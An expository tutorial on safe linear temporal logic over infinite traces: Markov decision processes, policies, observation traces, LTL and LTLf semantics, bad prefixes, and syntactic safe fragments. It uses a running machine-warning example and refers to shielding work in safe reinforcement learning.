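# Safe LTL over infinite traces and the probability that a policy satisfies it

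## The system, the policy and the observation trace

Safe linear temporal logic (safe LTL) is a formal language for stating requirements on systems that change step by step, such as "the robot never enters the closed zone". Every violation of such a requirement shows up after finitely many steps. Many systems behave partly at random, so even a good controller may not be certain to meet the requirement. The question is then how likely an agent is to never violate it when running forever under a fixed way of choosing actions, called a policy. Calculating this probability exactly requires a model of the system, a description of the policy, and a record of each run, called an observation trace, on which to judge the requirement.

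Pnueli introduced LTL to program verification in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), which treats the dependence of events on one another in time as the basic notion for proving a program correct. His programs could branch, but the branches had no probabilities. Engineers later applied LTL to controllers for machines that act under uncertainty. In *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2011), Ding, Smith and colleagues wrote a robot's task as an LTL formula and computed the control strategy with the highest probability of satisfying it. Shields, which restrict a learning agent to safe actions, are based on the same definitions.

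### The model and a running example

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states *S*, one of which is the start state, a set of actions *A* and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. This distribution depends only on the current state and action.

An example system is a machine that works through a job. It is working in state s₀, giving a warning in s₁, and finished in s₂. The available actions in s₁ are "cool" and "push"; in s₀ and s₂, the only action is "continue".

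| State | Action | Next: s₀ | Next: s₁ | Next: s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ (working) | continue | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| s₁ (warning) | cool | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| s₁ (warning) | push | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| s₂ (finished) | continue | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The machine starts in s₀, and the rule is "never two warnings in a row". A run breaks the rule exactly when the machine goes from s₁ directly back to s₁. In s₁, "cool" keeps the machine there with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns it to s₀, where another warning may follow. "Push" keeps it in s₁ with probability 0.4 and otherwise finishes the job.

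Definitions of an MDP vary in detail. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each state its own set of available actions, as the example requires. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) makes every action available in every state to simplify the notation. In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024), states are points in a continuous space, so a transition has a probability of landing in a region rather than on a single state. That paper also assumes that the designer does not know the dynamics and has to learn them from data. These differences do not change the notions of path, policy and trace.

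### Paths and policies

A path is an infinite sequence of states and actions, ω = x₀ a₀ x₁ a₁ x₂ …, where xₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action taken there, and every transition has positive probability. We use x for the states in a path because s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the names of the machine's three states. For example, one path of the machine starts in s₀, goes to s₁, returns to s₀ after "cool", then moves to s₂ and stays there. A finite path is a prefix of a path that ends in a state.

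A policy π maps the finite path so far to a probability distribution over the available actions. Examples are "always cool", "toss a fair coin between cool and push at each warning", and "push at the first warning and cool at every later one". The first two are memoryless, meaning they depend only on the present state. The third needs memory because it also depends on whether a warning has come before.

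The definition allows policies to use memory because rules about order in time can require it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. If the model's states distinguish only "open" from "closed", a policy that depends only on the current state cannot take into account whether the three seconds have passed. Goodall and colleagues note that memoryless policies are enough to maximise expected reward in an MDP, but in general not to maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula.

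Once the policy is fixed, no choices are left open, and the MDP and the policy together generate paths at random. The probability that the policy satisfies the rule is the total probability of the paths that satisfy it.

### Labels and the trace

Rules usually concern only some details of a state. The set *AP* contains the atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false in each state. The example has just one, w, for "warning". The labelling function L assigns to each state the set of atomic propositions true in it, so L(s₁) = {w} and L(s₀) = L(s₂) = ∅. The trace of a path ω is the infinite sequence of its labels, L(x₀) L(x₁) L(x₂) …, and a path satisfies a rule if its trace does.

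The path described above, from s₀ to s₁, back to s₀ and on to s₂, has the trace ∅ {w} ∅ ∅ ∅ …, which satisfies the rule. A path that begins s₀, s₁, s₁ has a trace that begins ∅ {w} {w}, which violates the rule at the third label, whatever labels follow.

Goodall and colleagues use a small Pac-Man game with two propositions. "Ghost" is true when the ghost and Pac-Man are in the same place, and "food" is true when Pac-Man picks up the food, so there are four possible labels regardless of the maze's size. In Reed and Lahijanian's continuous setting, each proposition is true when the system is inside a corresponding region of the state space. The state space has infinitely many points, but each trajectory still produces a sequence drawn from a finite set of labels.

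Actions do not appear in the trace, so the machine's labels cannot express a rule such as "never push twice". A modeller could make the rule expressible by storing the last action in the state and adding a proposition for it. Alshiekh and colleagues instead include actions in the letters of a trace, so that a rule can refer to them directly.

Terms and the exact form of a policy differ from work to work.

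| Work | Name for a path | Name for a trace | What a policy gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and Lahijanian | trajectory | observation trace | one action, from the finite path so far |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | history | trace | a distribution over actions, from the finite path so far |
| Goodall and colleagues | path | label sequence | a distribution over actions, from the finite path so far |
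| Ding and colleagues | path | word | one action, from the step number and the present state |

The last column affects which policies count as candidates. The coin-tossing policy fits the 2026 definitions but not the two older ones. "Push at the first warning and cool later" fits every definition in the table except Ding and colleagues', because the step number and the present state do not determine how many warnings have already come.

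### Why runs are infinite

Earlier verification methods dealt with programs that begin and end, and that are correct if they compute the right output from their input. Pnueli considered infinite runs because operating systems and real-time programs are different. For them, halting is "rather an abnormal situation", and correctness depends on what they do while running, for instance whether an operating system eventually grants every request.

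The machine does finish, but there is no upper limit on how many steps it takes, because from s₀ it finishes at the next step with probability only 0.1. A check limited to the first hundred steps would miss a pair of warnings at steps 101 and 102. Discounting, the usual way to give later events less weight in reinforcement learning, has a related defect when applied to a safety cost. Goodall and colleagues point out that a policy can lower its discounted cost by pushing violations far into the future, without ever satisfying a rule such as "never collide".

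By convention, a run that ends is extended to an infinite one, so that a single definition covers both terminating and non-terminating runs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, repeat the final state of a terminating execution forever, and *Safety versus Liveness*, a page from a tutorial on the specification language TLA+, recommends thinking of finite behaviours in the same way. The model follows this convention in state s₂, where the machine loops with probability 1 and its trace continues ∅ ∅ ∅ … forever.

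Under the convention, the modeller chooses the label of the looping state, and the probability depends on that choice. Suppose an operator switches the machine off during its first warning. Repeating the final state, s₁, would give the padded trace two warnings in a row although the machine gave only one. A separate "switched off" state with an empty label avoids this. If s₂ carried the label {w}, perhaps because a lamp stays lit after the job, every run that finished would break the rule.

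"In a row" also refers to steps of the model, and *Safety versus Liveness* warns against assuming that a step from one state to the next represents time advancing. Where steps do follow a clock, the strictness of a rule such as "never two warnings in a row" depends on the sampling rate. A model that samples the machine ten times a second turns a one-second warning into about ten successive warnings, so the rule is far stricter there than in a model with one step per second.

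Reed and Lahijanian assume that the random disturbances on their system are bounded. They note that with unbounded disturbances, the probability of staying inside a bounded region forever is zero, so no controller could guarantee a rule that requires the system to stay there.

### Two senses of "observation"

Reed and Lahijanian call the sequence of labels the "observation trace". In reinforcement learning, however, an observation is usually what the agent receives before it acts, such as a sensor reading. The labels determine whether the rule is satisfied, and they can differ from the sensor readings the policy acts on.

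In the Pac-Man game they differ in content. The agent receives the positions and directions of the figures; the label contains only whether Pac-Man and the ghost coincide and whether Pac-Man is picking up the food. They can also differ because a sensor is wrong. Suppose the machine's warning detector is slow to reset:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | s₀ | s₁ | s₀ | s₂ | s₂ |
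| Label | ∅ | {w} | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| Sensor reading | no warning | warning | warning | no warning | no warning |

If the machine then stays in s₂, the path satisfies the rule even though the readings show two warnings in a row. The opposite error is more dangerous. If a path begins s₀, s₁, s₁ and the detector misses the second warning, the path has broken the rule but the readings show no violation.

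A faulty sensor reading, whether from noise or an attacker, does not change whether a given path satisfies the rule, but it can change which paths are likely, because the agent may act differently in response. The definition above, in which the policy takes the finite path as input, assumes that the agent knows the state exactly. If the agent's sensors are imperfect, the policy must take the sequence of readings as input instead, while the rule still applies to the labels.

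Ding and colleagues use "observation" in another sense. When their robot reaches a place, each proposition is true there with a given probability, because a road may be congested or an item may be missing from a room. The robot observes correctly which propositions are true, and it knows exactly where it is. The observations are random only because the truth of the propositions is random, so the observed propositions can serve as labels, and the problem reduces to one about a labelled MDP.

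Accurate labels can also omit facts that the designer cares about. If w means "the warning lamp is lit", a motor can overheat for ten steps with the lamp off and not break the rule. The rule has the same probability in any two models that produce the same traces with the same probabilities, even if the motor burns out in one and stays cool in the other. In the Pac-Man game, a ghost one square away has no effect on the label, so a policy that often leads to near misses can satisfy "never meet the ghost" with probability 1. A designer who cares about heat or near misses has to add propositions for them.

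### Shields

A shield keeps a learning agent from taking unsafe actions during and after training. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning from earlier work by Bloem and others, who attached shields to systems to enforce safety rules while they run. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Designers compute the shield in advance from the safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The computation must account for later steps as well as the next one, because a car heading for a cliff must brake long before it reaches the edge.

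Hamel-De le Court and colleagues define a separate map from states to the shield's observations, so the shield's input can differ from both the label and the agent's observation. The shield can then work on a coarser description of the system than the agent does.

"Unsafe" may mean that a violation is possible at all, or that it is too probable. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the environment as an opponent in a game and require a strategy that avoids violation whatever the opponent does. By that standard the example has no shield, because both "cool" and "push" can lead from one warning to the next, and the machine can reach s₁ from s₀ whatever the agent does. Reed and Lahijanian object that game-based shields may leave no action that counts as safe. Their own shield is the largest set of policies they can identify under which the probability of breaking the rule stays below a chosen number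 p. For the machine, building such a shield would mean finding which ways of choosing between "cool" and "push" keep the probability of two successive warnings, over the whole infinite run, below p.

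## When an infinite trace satisfies an LTL formula

To check the rule "never two warnings in a row" on a trace, we check at every step whether there is a warning at that step and another at the next. The answer can change along the trace, so the truth of an LTL formula depends on a position as well as on the trace. Let τ = b₀ b₁ b₂ … be a trace with label bᵢ at step i. The notation τ, i ⊨ φ means that τ satisfies the formula φ at position i. The trace satisfies φ if it satisfies φ at position 0.

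### The basic clauses

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues define this relation by induction, starting with single propositions and building up to larger formulas:

| Formula | τ satisfies it at position i exactly when |
|---|---|
| p | p is in bᵢ |
| ¬φ ("not") | τ does not satisfy φ at i |
| φ ∧ ψ ("and") | τ satisfies both φ and ψ at i |
| X φ ("next") | τ satisfies φ at i + 1 |
| φ U ψ ("until") | τ satisfies ψ at some position j ≥ i, and φ at every position from i up to but not including j |

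The other connectives are abbreviations. φ ∨ ψ ("or") is short for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and φ → ψ ("if φ, then ψ") is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ. The formula ⊤ is true at every position and ⊥ at none.

"Until" is stricter here than in everyday English because ψ must become true at some point. It is also more lenient when ψ is already true at position i, because the formula then holds at i even if φ is never true. The roles of φ and ψ are easy to confuse. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) gives the same formal clause but swaps φ and ψ when explaining it in words.

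In *Principles of Model Checking* (2008), Baier and Katoen evaluate a formula on the rest of the trace from step i onwards, which is equivalent to evaluating it at position i. They point out that the single label bᵢ is not enough. For instance, the truth of X(p U q) at position 0 can depend on b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on without limit.

### Eventually, always, weak until and release

Four more operators can be built from these clauses.

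| Operator | Definition | Meaning at position i |
|---|---|---|
| F φ ("eventually") | ⊤ U φ | φ is true now or at some later position |
| G φ ("always") | ¬F¬φ | φ is true now and at every later position |
| φ W ψ ("weak until") | (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ | φ is true until ψ becomes true, or forever if ψ never does |
| φ R ψ ("release") | ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ) | ψ is true up to and including the first position where φ is true, or forever if there is none |

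All four operators take the present position into account. For example, F p is true now if p is true now, even if p is never true again, and G p is false now if p is false now, even if p is true at every later position.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses only X and W as basic temporal operators. It defines G φ as φ W ⊥, which requires φ to hold forever because ⊥ never becomes true, and φ R ψ as ψ W (φ ∧ ψ). Plain ψ W φ would be too weak for release because it allows ψ to be false at the step where φ becomes true.

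U and W differ on the trace {p} {p} {p} …, where p always holds and q never does. On this trace, p U q is false because q never holds, while p W q is true because G p is true. No finite prefix of the trace is enough to establish that p U q is false, because q could still hold at the next position.

Baier and Katoen explain the difference with an equation that holds whether κ is p U q or p W q: κ ≡ q ∨ (p ∧ X κ). It means that κ is true now exactly when either q is true now, or p is true now and κ is true at the next step. On this trace, the equation reduces to "κ is true at a position exactly when it is true at the next one", so it has two solutions, one true everywhere and one false everywhere. On every trace, until is the smallest solution and weak until is the largest.

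Let the proposition d, "done", be true only in the machine's finished state s₂. The formula ¬w U d requires the machine to finish without a warning beforehand. ¬w W d also forbids warnings before the finish but lets the machine work forever. The path that stays in s₀ forever satisfies ¬w W d and violates ¬w U d.

### The running rule on two traces

In LTL the rule about warnings is G(w → X¬w), which means that if any position has a warning, the next position has none. We again use the path from s₀ to s₁, back to s₀ and on to s₂ as an example.

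| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | ∅ | {w} | ∅ | ∅ |
| w | false | true | false | false |
| X¬w | false | true | true | true |
| w → X¬w | true | true | true | true |

At position 0, X¬w is false because the next position has a warning, but the implication is true because position 0 has none. The labels from position 3 onwards are all empty, so one column covers all of them. The implication is true at every position, so the trace satisfies the rule.

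Now suppose the machine stays in s₁ for one extra step before it returns to s₀ and finishes.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | ∅ | {w} | {w} | ∅ | ∅ |
| w | false | true | true | false | false |
| X¬w | false | false | true | true | true |
| w → X¬w | true | false | true | true | true |
| G(w → X¬w) | false | false | true | true | true |

The implication fails at position 1, although checking this requires the label at position 2. The whole formula is true at position 2 and every later position, but the trace still violates the rule because a trace satisfies a formula only if the formula is true at position 0. Some participants in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of mistakes in reading and writing LTL, may have overlooked this. The paper suggests that they assumed they could skip an initial part of the trace when matching it to a formula.

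Every trace satisfies either a formula or its negation, but a system may satisfy neither. For example, the machine can produce both of the traces above, so neither the rule nor its negation holds on all its paths.

### Counting steps

Repeated X operators can express deadlines. Xⁱ φ means φ with i copies of X in front. Baier and Katoen define F≤k φ as φ ∨ X φ ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ φ, which requires φ to be true now or within k steps. They define G≤k φ as ¬F≤k ¬φ, which requires φ now and at each of the next k steps, k + 1 positions in all. With an X in front, either formula starts one step later and leaves out the present. In their example, a counter outputs 1 in every fourth cycle. The requirement that the output be 0 for the three steps after each 1 is written G(y → X G≤2 ¬y), where y means that the output is 1.

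Kwiatkowska's lecture slides *Probabilistic Model Checking* define the bounded until, φ U≤k ψ, as ordinary until with the extra condition that ψ must hold within k steps. The count starts at the present position, so the formula is satisfied immediately if ψ holds there.

Baier and Katoen let X stand for a unit of time only in synchronous systems, where all parts step at the same time. In their example, two independent traffic lights take steps in turn. The rule "after green, yellow at the next step" fails for one light if the other changes first.

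### A bounded rule that needs an extra X

Reed and Lahijanian illustrate the bounded operators with a rule about two regions, p₁ and p₂. After a visit to p₁, the system may not visit p₁ again until it has seen p₂ or 10 time steps have passed, whichever comes first. They write it as

□(p₁ → (¬p₁ U≤10 p₂) ∨ (□≤10 ¬p₁)),

where □ is another symbol for G. They do not spell out the bounded operators but refer to Baier and Katoen's book for them.

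With the standard definitions, the formula does not express this rule. If p₁ is true at position i, both alternatives on the right must also be evaluated at i. The alternative □≤10 ¬p₁ is false there because it requires p₁ to be false at i. The bounded until requires p₁ to be false at every position before p₂ holds, so it is true exactly when p₂ is true at i. The whole formula is therefore equivalent to G(p₁ → p₂), "whenever the system is in p₁, it is also in p₂", and the number 10 has no effect. If the two regions do not overlap, the formula forbids any visit to p₁.

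An X after the arrow moves the evaluation to the following step:

G(p₁ → X((¬p₁ U≤9 p₂) ∨ (G≤9 ¬p₁))).

The bound changes from 10 to 9 because G≤9, evaluated one step after the visit, covers the ten steps that follow the visit. A bound of 10 would make the ban last eleven steps. The English sentence is ambiguous about whether a return at the tenth step is allowed; if it is, the bound should be 8. The table compares the two formulas on traces where p₁ and p₂ are true only at the listed positions.

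| p₁ true at | p₂ true at | Rule in words | Formula as printed | Formula with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | 4 | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| 0 and 5 | never | violated | violated | violated |
| 0 and 11 | never | satisfied | violated | satisfied |

The printed formula is stricter than the corrected one. If p₂ holds at every visit to p₁, then it also holds at the first return to p₁, which satisfies the corrected formula. A shield for the printed formula would therefore also enforce the corrected one, but it would block many harmless actions.

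This problem does not affect the formula of the same shape in Reed and Lahijanian's charging station experiment. That formula says that an agent that has been in a wet area must not enter the station until it has visited a drying area or three time steps have passed. Being wet triggers the ban, and an agent can be wet while away from the station, so evaluating the right-hand side at the present position causes no contradiction.

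Their satellite experiment has a different mistake in its use of X. They describe the requirement as "remain safe for the next two time steps" but write it as ○(¬b) ∧ ○(¬b), where ○ is X and b marks an unsafe state. The second condition repeats the first, so the formula covers only the next step. Covering both steps would require X¬b ∧ X X¬b.

### Formulas on finite traces

Many planning problems and business processes end, so researchers often evaluate LTL formulas for them on finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi call this version LTLf. It has the same formulas as LTL, but its clauses apply only to positions up to the last one. G p then means that p is true until the end of the trace, and X φ is true only if there is a next position and φ is true there.

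At the last position of a finite trace, X φ is false for every φ, even ⊤, because there is no next position. X¬φ and ¬X φ are equivalent on infinite traces, but at the last position of a finite trace X¬φ is false and ¬X φ is true. Some authors add a "weak next" operator, which is true at the last position and otherwise works like X.

The running rule, that there are never two warnings in a row, can be written as G(w → X¬w) or G(w → ¬X w). These formulas are equivalent on infinite traces but can differ on finite ones. For example, the finite trace ∅ {w} ends with a single warning. G(w → X¬w) is false on it because there is no next position at which the warning could be absent. G(w → ¬X w) is true on it, which matches the intention of the rule. Someone who moves the rule from infinite to finite traces therefore has to choose between the two formulas.

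Other formulas change meaning more drastically between infinite and finite traces. On infinite traces, G F w means that infinitely many positions have a warning, and F G w means that every position from some point on has one. The trace {w} ∅ {w} ∅ … satisfies G F w but not F G w. On finite traces, both formulas mean only that the last position has a warning, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out.

The same formula can be true of a finite trace and false of an infinite trace that begins with it, or the other way round. G p is true of the complete trace {p} {p} {p}. When those three labels only begin an infinite trace, G p is true if p holds at every later step and false if p ever fails. F p is false of the complete trace ∅ ∅ ∅, but it can still be true of a longer trace that begins the same way.

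A finite trace can also be embedded in an infinite one. De Giacomo and Vardi do this with an extra proposition, Tail, which is true up to the end of the original trace and false afterwards. They translate X φ as X(Tail ∧ φ), so a step into the padding does not count as a next step. If a run is instead padded only with empty labels, the trace ∅ {w} satisfies G(w → X¬w), because the first padding label counts as a next step without a warning.

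### "Some prefix" and "every prefix"

An infinite trace has no last position, but we can still evaluate an LTLf formula on its finite prefixes. Aminof, Cooper and colleagues study two ways to do so in *Probabilistic Synthesis and Verification for LTL on Finite Traces* (2024). In the "some prefix" reading, an infinite trace satisfies a formula if at least one of its finite prefixes does, as if the agent chose when to stop the run. In the "every prefix" reading, all of its finite prefixes must satisfy the formula, as if the environment chose.

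Under the "some prefix" reading, a formula and its negation can both be true of the same trace. Aminof and colleagues give the example of a fair coin that initially shows heads and is then flipped forever. The prefix containing only the first position satisfies "always heads", so the probability that some prefix satisfies the formula is 1. With probability 1 the coin also shows tails at some point, and every prefix that includes that point satisfies the negation. The two probabilities therefore add up to 2. The complement of "some prefix satisfies φ" is "every prefix satisfies ¬φ", and the probabilities of these two events add up to 1.

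Applied to the machine, which always starts without a warning, the readings give very different rules:

| Formula | Infinite trace | Some prefix | Every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(w → X¬w) | never two warnings in a row | always satisfied | no warning at all |
| G(w → ¬X w) | never two warnings in a row | always satisfied | never two warnings in a row |

The "some prefix" reading makes the rule trivial, because the prefix that contains only the first label ∅ already satisfies it. The "every prefix" reading of G(w → X¬w) is too strict, because the prefix that ends at the first warning has no next position, so X¬w is false there. Only the "every prefix" reading of G(w → ¬X w) agrees with the original rule.

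The choice of reading also affects how hard a formula is to check. Aminof and colleagues study how to decide whether a Markov chain, a system without choices, satisfies an LTLf formula with probability 1. Under the "every prefix" reading, an algorithm needs memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Under the "some prefix" reading, the memory can grow exponentially.

Neither reading can express "infinitely many warnings", because that depends on more than whether some prefix or every prefix has a given property. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) therefore adds the readings "infinitely many prefixes" and "all but finitely many prefixes". G F w then becomes "infinitely many prefixes end with a warning". As *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) notes, Boolean combinations of the four readings express exactly the same properties of infinite traces as LTL.

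Translating from LTL into this language takes care because LTL formulas refer to the positions where something starts to be true, while prefixes are identified by where they end. For example, suppose the requirement is that infinitely many warnings have a "done" somewhere after them. The trace {w} {d} {d} {d} … violates it, since it has only one such warning, yet infinitely many of its prefixes contain a warning followed by "done". *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) therefore counts a prefix only if it ends exactly where the condition for some earlier position is first met. In the example, only the prefix {w} {d} counts. Several warnings can share one such endpoint, but only finitely many, since they all lie within the same finite prefix. So infinitely many prefixes count exactly when infinitely many warnings have a "done" after them.

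## Which LTL formulas are safe

A formula is safe if each of its violations becomes certain at some step. The rule "never two warnings in a row" is safe, because any run of the machine that breaks it does so at a particular step. The formula ¬w U d, "finish without a warning beforehand", is not safe. A run that stays in s₀ forever violates it, but the violation never becomes certain, because at every step the machine could still finish.

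### Bad prefixes

A finite trace u is a bad prefix of a formula φ if no infinite trace that begins with u satisfies φ. The formula is safe if every infinite trace that violates it has a bad prefix. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this definition, which does not restrict the LTL operators a safe formula may contain.

The bad prefixes of G(w → X¬w) are the finite traces that contain two consecutive {w} labels. Every finite extension of a bad prefix is also bad. A bad prefix is minimal if none of its shorter prefixes is bad, so ∅ {w} {w} is minimal and ∅ {w} {w} ∅ is not.

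The table applies the definition to six formulas.

| Formula | Safe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| G¬p | yes | Any prefix that contains p is bad. |
| p W q | yes | A violating trace has a first position without p, and q has not held up to and including that position. The prefix that ends there is bad. |
| F≤10 p | yes | Eleven labels without p form a bad prefix. |
| F p | no | The trace ∅ ∅ ∅ … violates it, but p could still come after any prefix. |
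| p U q | no | The trace {p} {p} {p} … violates it, but q could still come after any prefix. |
| GF p | no | Any prefix could continue with p true at every later step. |

F p and GF p have no bad prefixes, which makes them liveness formulas. The formula p U q has bad prefixes, such as the single label ∅, but it is not safe, because a formula is safe only if every violating trace has a bad prefix. The trace {p} {p} {p} … violates p U q and has no bad prefix.

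The trace {p} {p} {p} … is the only one that violates p U q without having a bad prefix. Faran and Kupferman (2016), in *Spanning the Spectrum from Safety to Liveness*, measure how close a formula comes to being safe by the probability that a random violating trace has a bad prefix, where a fair coin is tossed for each proposition at each step. This probability is 1 for p U q, because the coins produce {p} {p} {p} … with probability 0. It is ½ for p ∧ FG p, because a random trace violates the formula with probability 1 but has a bad prefix only if p is false at the start. These values depend on generating traces with fair coins. A system that can get stuck in a state labelled {p} may violate p U q with positive probability without producing a bad prefix.

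The definition of a bad prefix considers all continuations, including those that the system cannot produce. For example, once the machine has finished, it can give no more warnings, so it can no longer satisfy GF w, "infinitely many warnings". The prefix ∅ {d} is still not bad for GF w, because some infinite traces begin with it and contain infinitely many warnings. In *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, Kupferman and Gal Vardi also define bad prefixes relative to a system, counting only the continuations that the system can produce. The prefix ∅ {d} is bad relative to the machine. Safety in the ordinary sense depends only on the formula, so a designer can check it before building a model.

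### Origins of the definition

Lamport distinguished safety from liveness in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). Informally, a safety property is that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider gave the definition in terms of bad prefixes in 1985.

Lamport also published a stricter formal definition in 1985, which adds the requirement that repeating a label in a trace never changes whether the trace has the property. "Never two warnings in a row" fails this requirement because repeating the label {w} turns one warning into two. The rule is safe by Alpern and Schneider's definition but not by Lamport's.

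Sistla (1994) studied how to recognise safe formulas, both from their syntax and by an algorithm. Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, used safety to simplify verification. General methods for checking an LTL formula look for a loop the system can repeat forever while violating the formula. For a safe formula, it is enough to look for a bad prefix, which only requires finding which states the system can reach.

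### Safe formulas and closed sets

Safety can also be described using topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness and limits. Faran and Kupferman use the standard distance between traces, which is 2⁻ⁱ if the traces first differ at position i, so two traces are close if they agree for a long time. For example, the traces ∅ ∅ {d} … and ∅ ∅ ∅ … are at distance ¼.

A trace τ is a limit of a set of traces if, for every n, the set contains a trace that agrees with τ on the first n labels. A set is closed if it contains all its limits. Similarly, the interval from 0 to 1 is closed if it includes both endpoints, but not if it leaves out 0, because ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on are in the interval and approach 0.

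A formula φ is safe exactly when the set of traces that satisfy it is closed. Let τ be a trace that violates φ. If τ has no bad prefix, every prefix of τ can continue to a trace that satisfies φ, so τ is a limit of satisfying traces. Conversely, if τ is a limit of satisfying traces, every prefix of τ has a satisfying continuation, so none is bad.

F d is not safe. The traces in which d first holds at step 1, step 2, step 3 and so on all satisfy F d, but they approach the trace ∅ ∅ ∅ …, which does not.

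A formula is co-safe if its negation is safe. Every trace that satisfies a co-safe formula has a good prefix, meaning that every continuation of that prefix satisfies the formula. For example, F d is co-safe because any prefix that contains d is good. The traces that satisfy a co-safe formula form an open set. Some formulas are both safe and co-safe, such as F≤10 p, because the first eleven labels determine whether it holds. Faran and Kupferman cite a result that the properties that are both safe and co-safe are exactly the bounded ones, which automata without cycles can recognise.

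The satisfying traces of a liveness formula form a dense set, so they come arbitrarily close to every trace. It follows from the topology that every property of traces is the conjunction of a safe property and a liveness property. For example, p U q is equivalent to (p W q) ∧ F q. The first part rules out p failing before q holds, and the second requires q to hold eventually.

### A syntax that guarantees safety

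Checking every violating trace for a bad prefix by hand is impractical, so many papers use a restricted grammar that produces only safe formulas. The grammar allows negation only directly in front of atomic propositions. It includes ∧, ∨, X, G and either W or R, but not F or U.

We can show that these formulas are safe by induction on their structure. The first label of a trace determines whether p or ¬p holds. Now suppose φ and ψ are safe. Then X φ is safe, and its bad prefixes are those of φ with any one label in front. If G φ is false, φ is false at some position, and a finite part of the trace starting there is a bad prefix for φ. The prefix of the trace that ends with this part is therefore bad for G φ. If φ W ψ is false, there is a position j at which φ is false, and ψ is false at every position up to and including j. Each of these finitely many violations has its own bad prefix, so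 a prefix of the trace that covers all of them is bad for φ W ψ. The cases of ∧ and ∨ are similar.

The argument does not work for U, since p U q can also fail because q never holds, which no finite prefix can establish.

The grammar applies to a formula after all negations have been moved inwards to the propositions. The rule G(w → X¬w) becomes G(¬w ∨ X¬w), which belongs to the fragment. The formula ¬F w also belongs, despite the F, because it becomes G¬w, but ¬G w does not, because it becomes F¬w.

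Papers on safe LTL present the fragment differently.

| Work | Temporal operators | How it defines safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reed and Lahijanian | X, G | by the grammar |
| Adalat and colleagues | X, W | by the grammar |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | X, U (all of LTL) | by bad prefixes |

Adalat and colleagues' grammar covers the whole fragment, since G and R can be written with W. Reed and Lahijanian's grammar can express bounded versions of until and always using X, but it doesn't cover the whole fragment because it has no formula equivalent to p W q.

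To prove this, we choose any formula in the grammar and a number n larger than its number of X operators. The first trace repeats the following block forever: n labels {p}, one label {q}, n labels {p}, one label ∅. The second trace is the same except that it starts halfway through the block. The first trace satisfies p W q because {q} ends the initial stretch of {p}, while the second violates it because ∅ comes before the first {q}.

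The chosen formula has the same truth value on both traces. Both keep repeating the same block, so each subformula G φ has a single truth value at all positions of both traces. Once we replace these subformulas by their truth values, only X operators and propositions remain. What remains depends on at most the first n labels, which are all {p} in both traces.

The gap affects whether the paper's definition lets a designer write rules such as "no entry until the operator gives permission", where permission may never come. The paper's shielding method works with the complement of the specification rather than with individual operators, so it does not seem to need the narrow grammar.

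### Safe formulas outside the syntax

The formula (p U q) ∨ G p contains U and has no negations to push inward, so it lies outside the fragment. It is still safe, because it is the definition of p W q. Membership in the fragment is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary.

In this example, an equivalent formula inside the fragment is easy to find. *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2022) proves that every safe LTL formula has such an equivalent, with negation only on propositions and with X and R as the only temporal operators. (The paper also lists a weak next operator, but on infinite traces it is the same as X.) R can express weak until, because p W q is equivalent to q R (p ∨ q).

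That paper's formal definition gives the correct operators, but its abstract and introduction swap them, listing "until" for the safe fragment and "release" for the co-safe one. If the safe fragment included until, it would contain p U q, which is not a safety property.

The proof works with co-safe formulas, whose negations are the safe ones. It has three main steps:

1. A property that LTL can express is co-safe exactly when it has the form "some finite prefix satisfies ψ", where ψ is an LTLf formula.
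2. First-order logic, which has variables for positions, can express this condition as "there is a position y such that …". The rest of the formula refers only to positions up to y.
3. Because the formula never makes a claim about all later positions without limit, it can be translated back into temporal logic with X and U alone. Negating the result turns U into R.

The negation of "some finite prefix satisfies ψ" is "every finite prefix satisfies ¬ψ". The safe properties of LTL are therefore exactly those that LTLf can express when a formula must hold on every finite prefix.

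Chang, Manna and Pnueli stated in 1992 that the syntactic and semantic definitions of safe LTL are equivalent. According to Cimatti and colleagues, the 1992 proof was only a sketch that relied on two difficult translations from other works, and some authors still described the question as open in 2021. The newer proof is self-contained, but it is not a practical way to rewrite formulas because its third step can make a formula grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

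Both proofs use another normal form, G α, where α refers only to the present and the past. The rule about warnings becomes G¬(w ∧ Y w), where Y means "at the previous step" and is always false at position 0. A monitor can evaluate α at each step from the labels so far, and the first step at which α is false completes a bad prefix.

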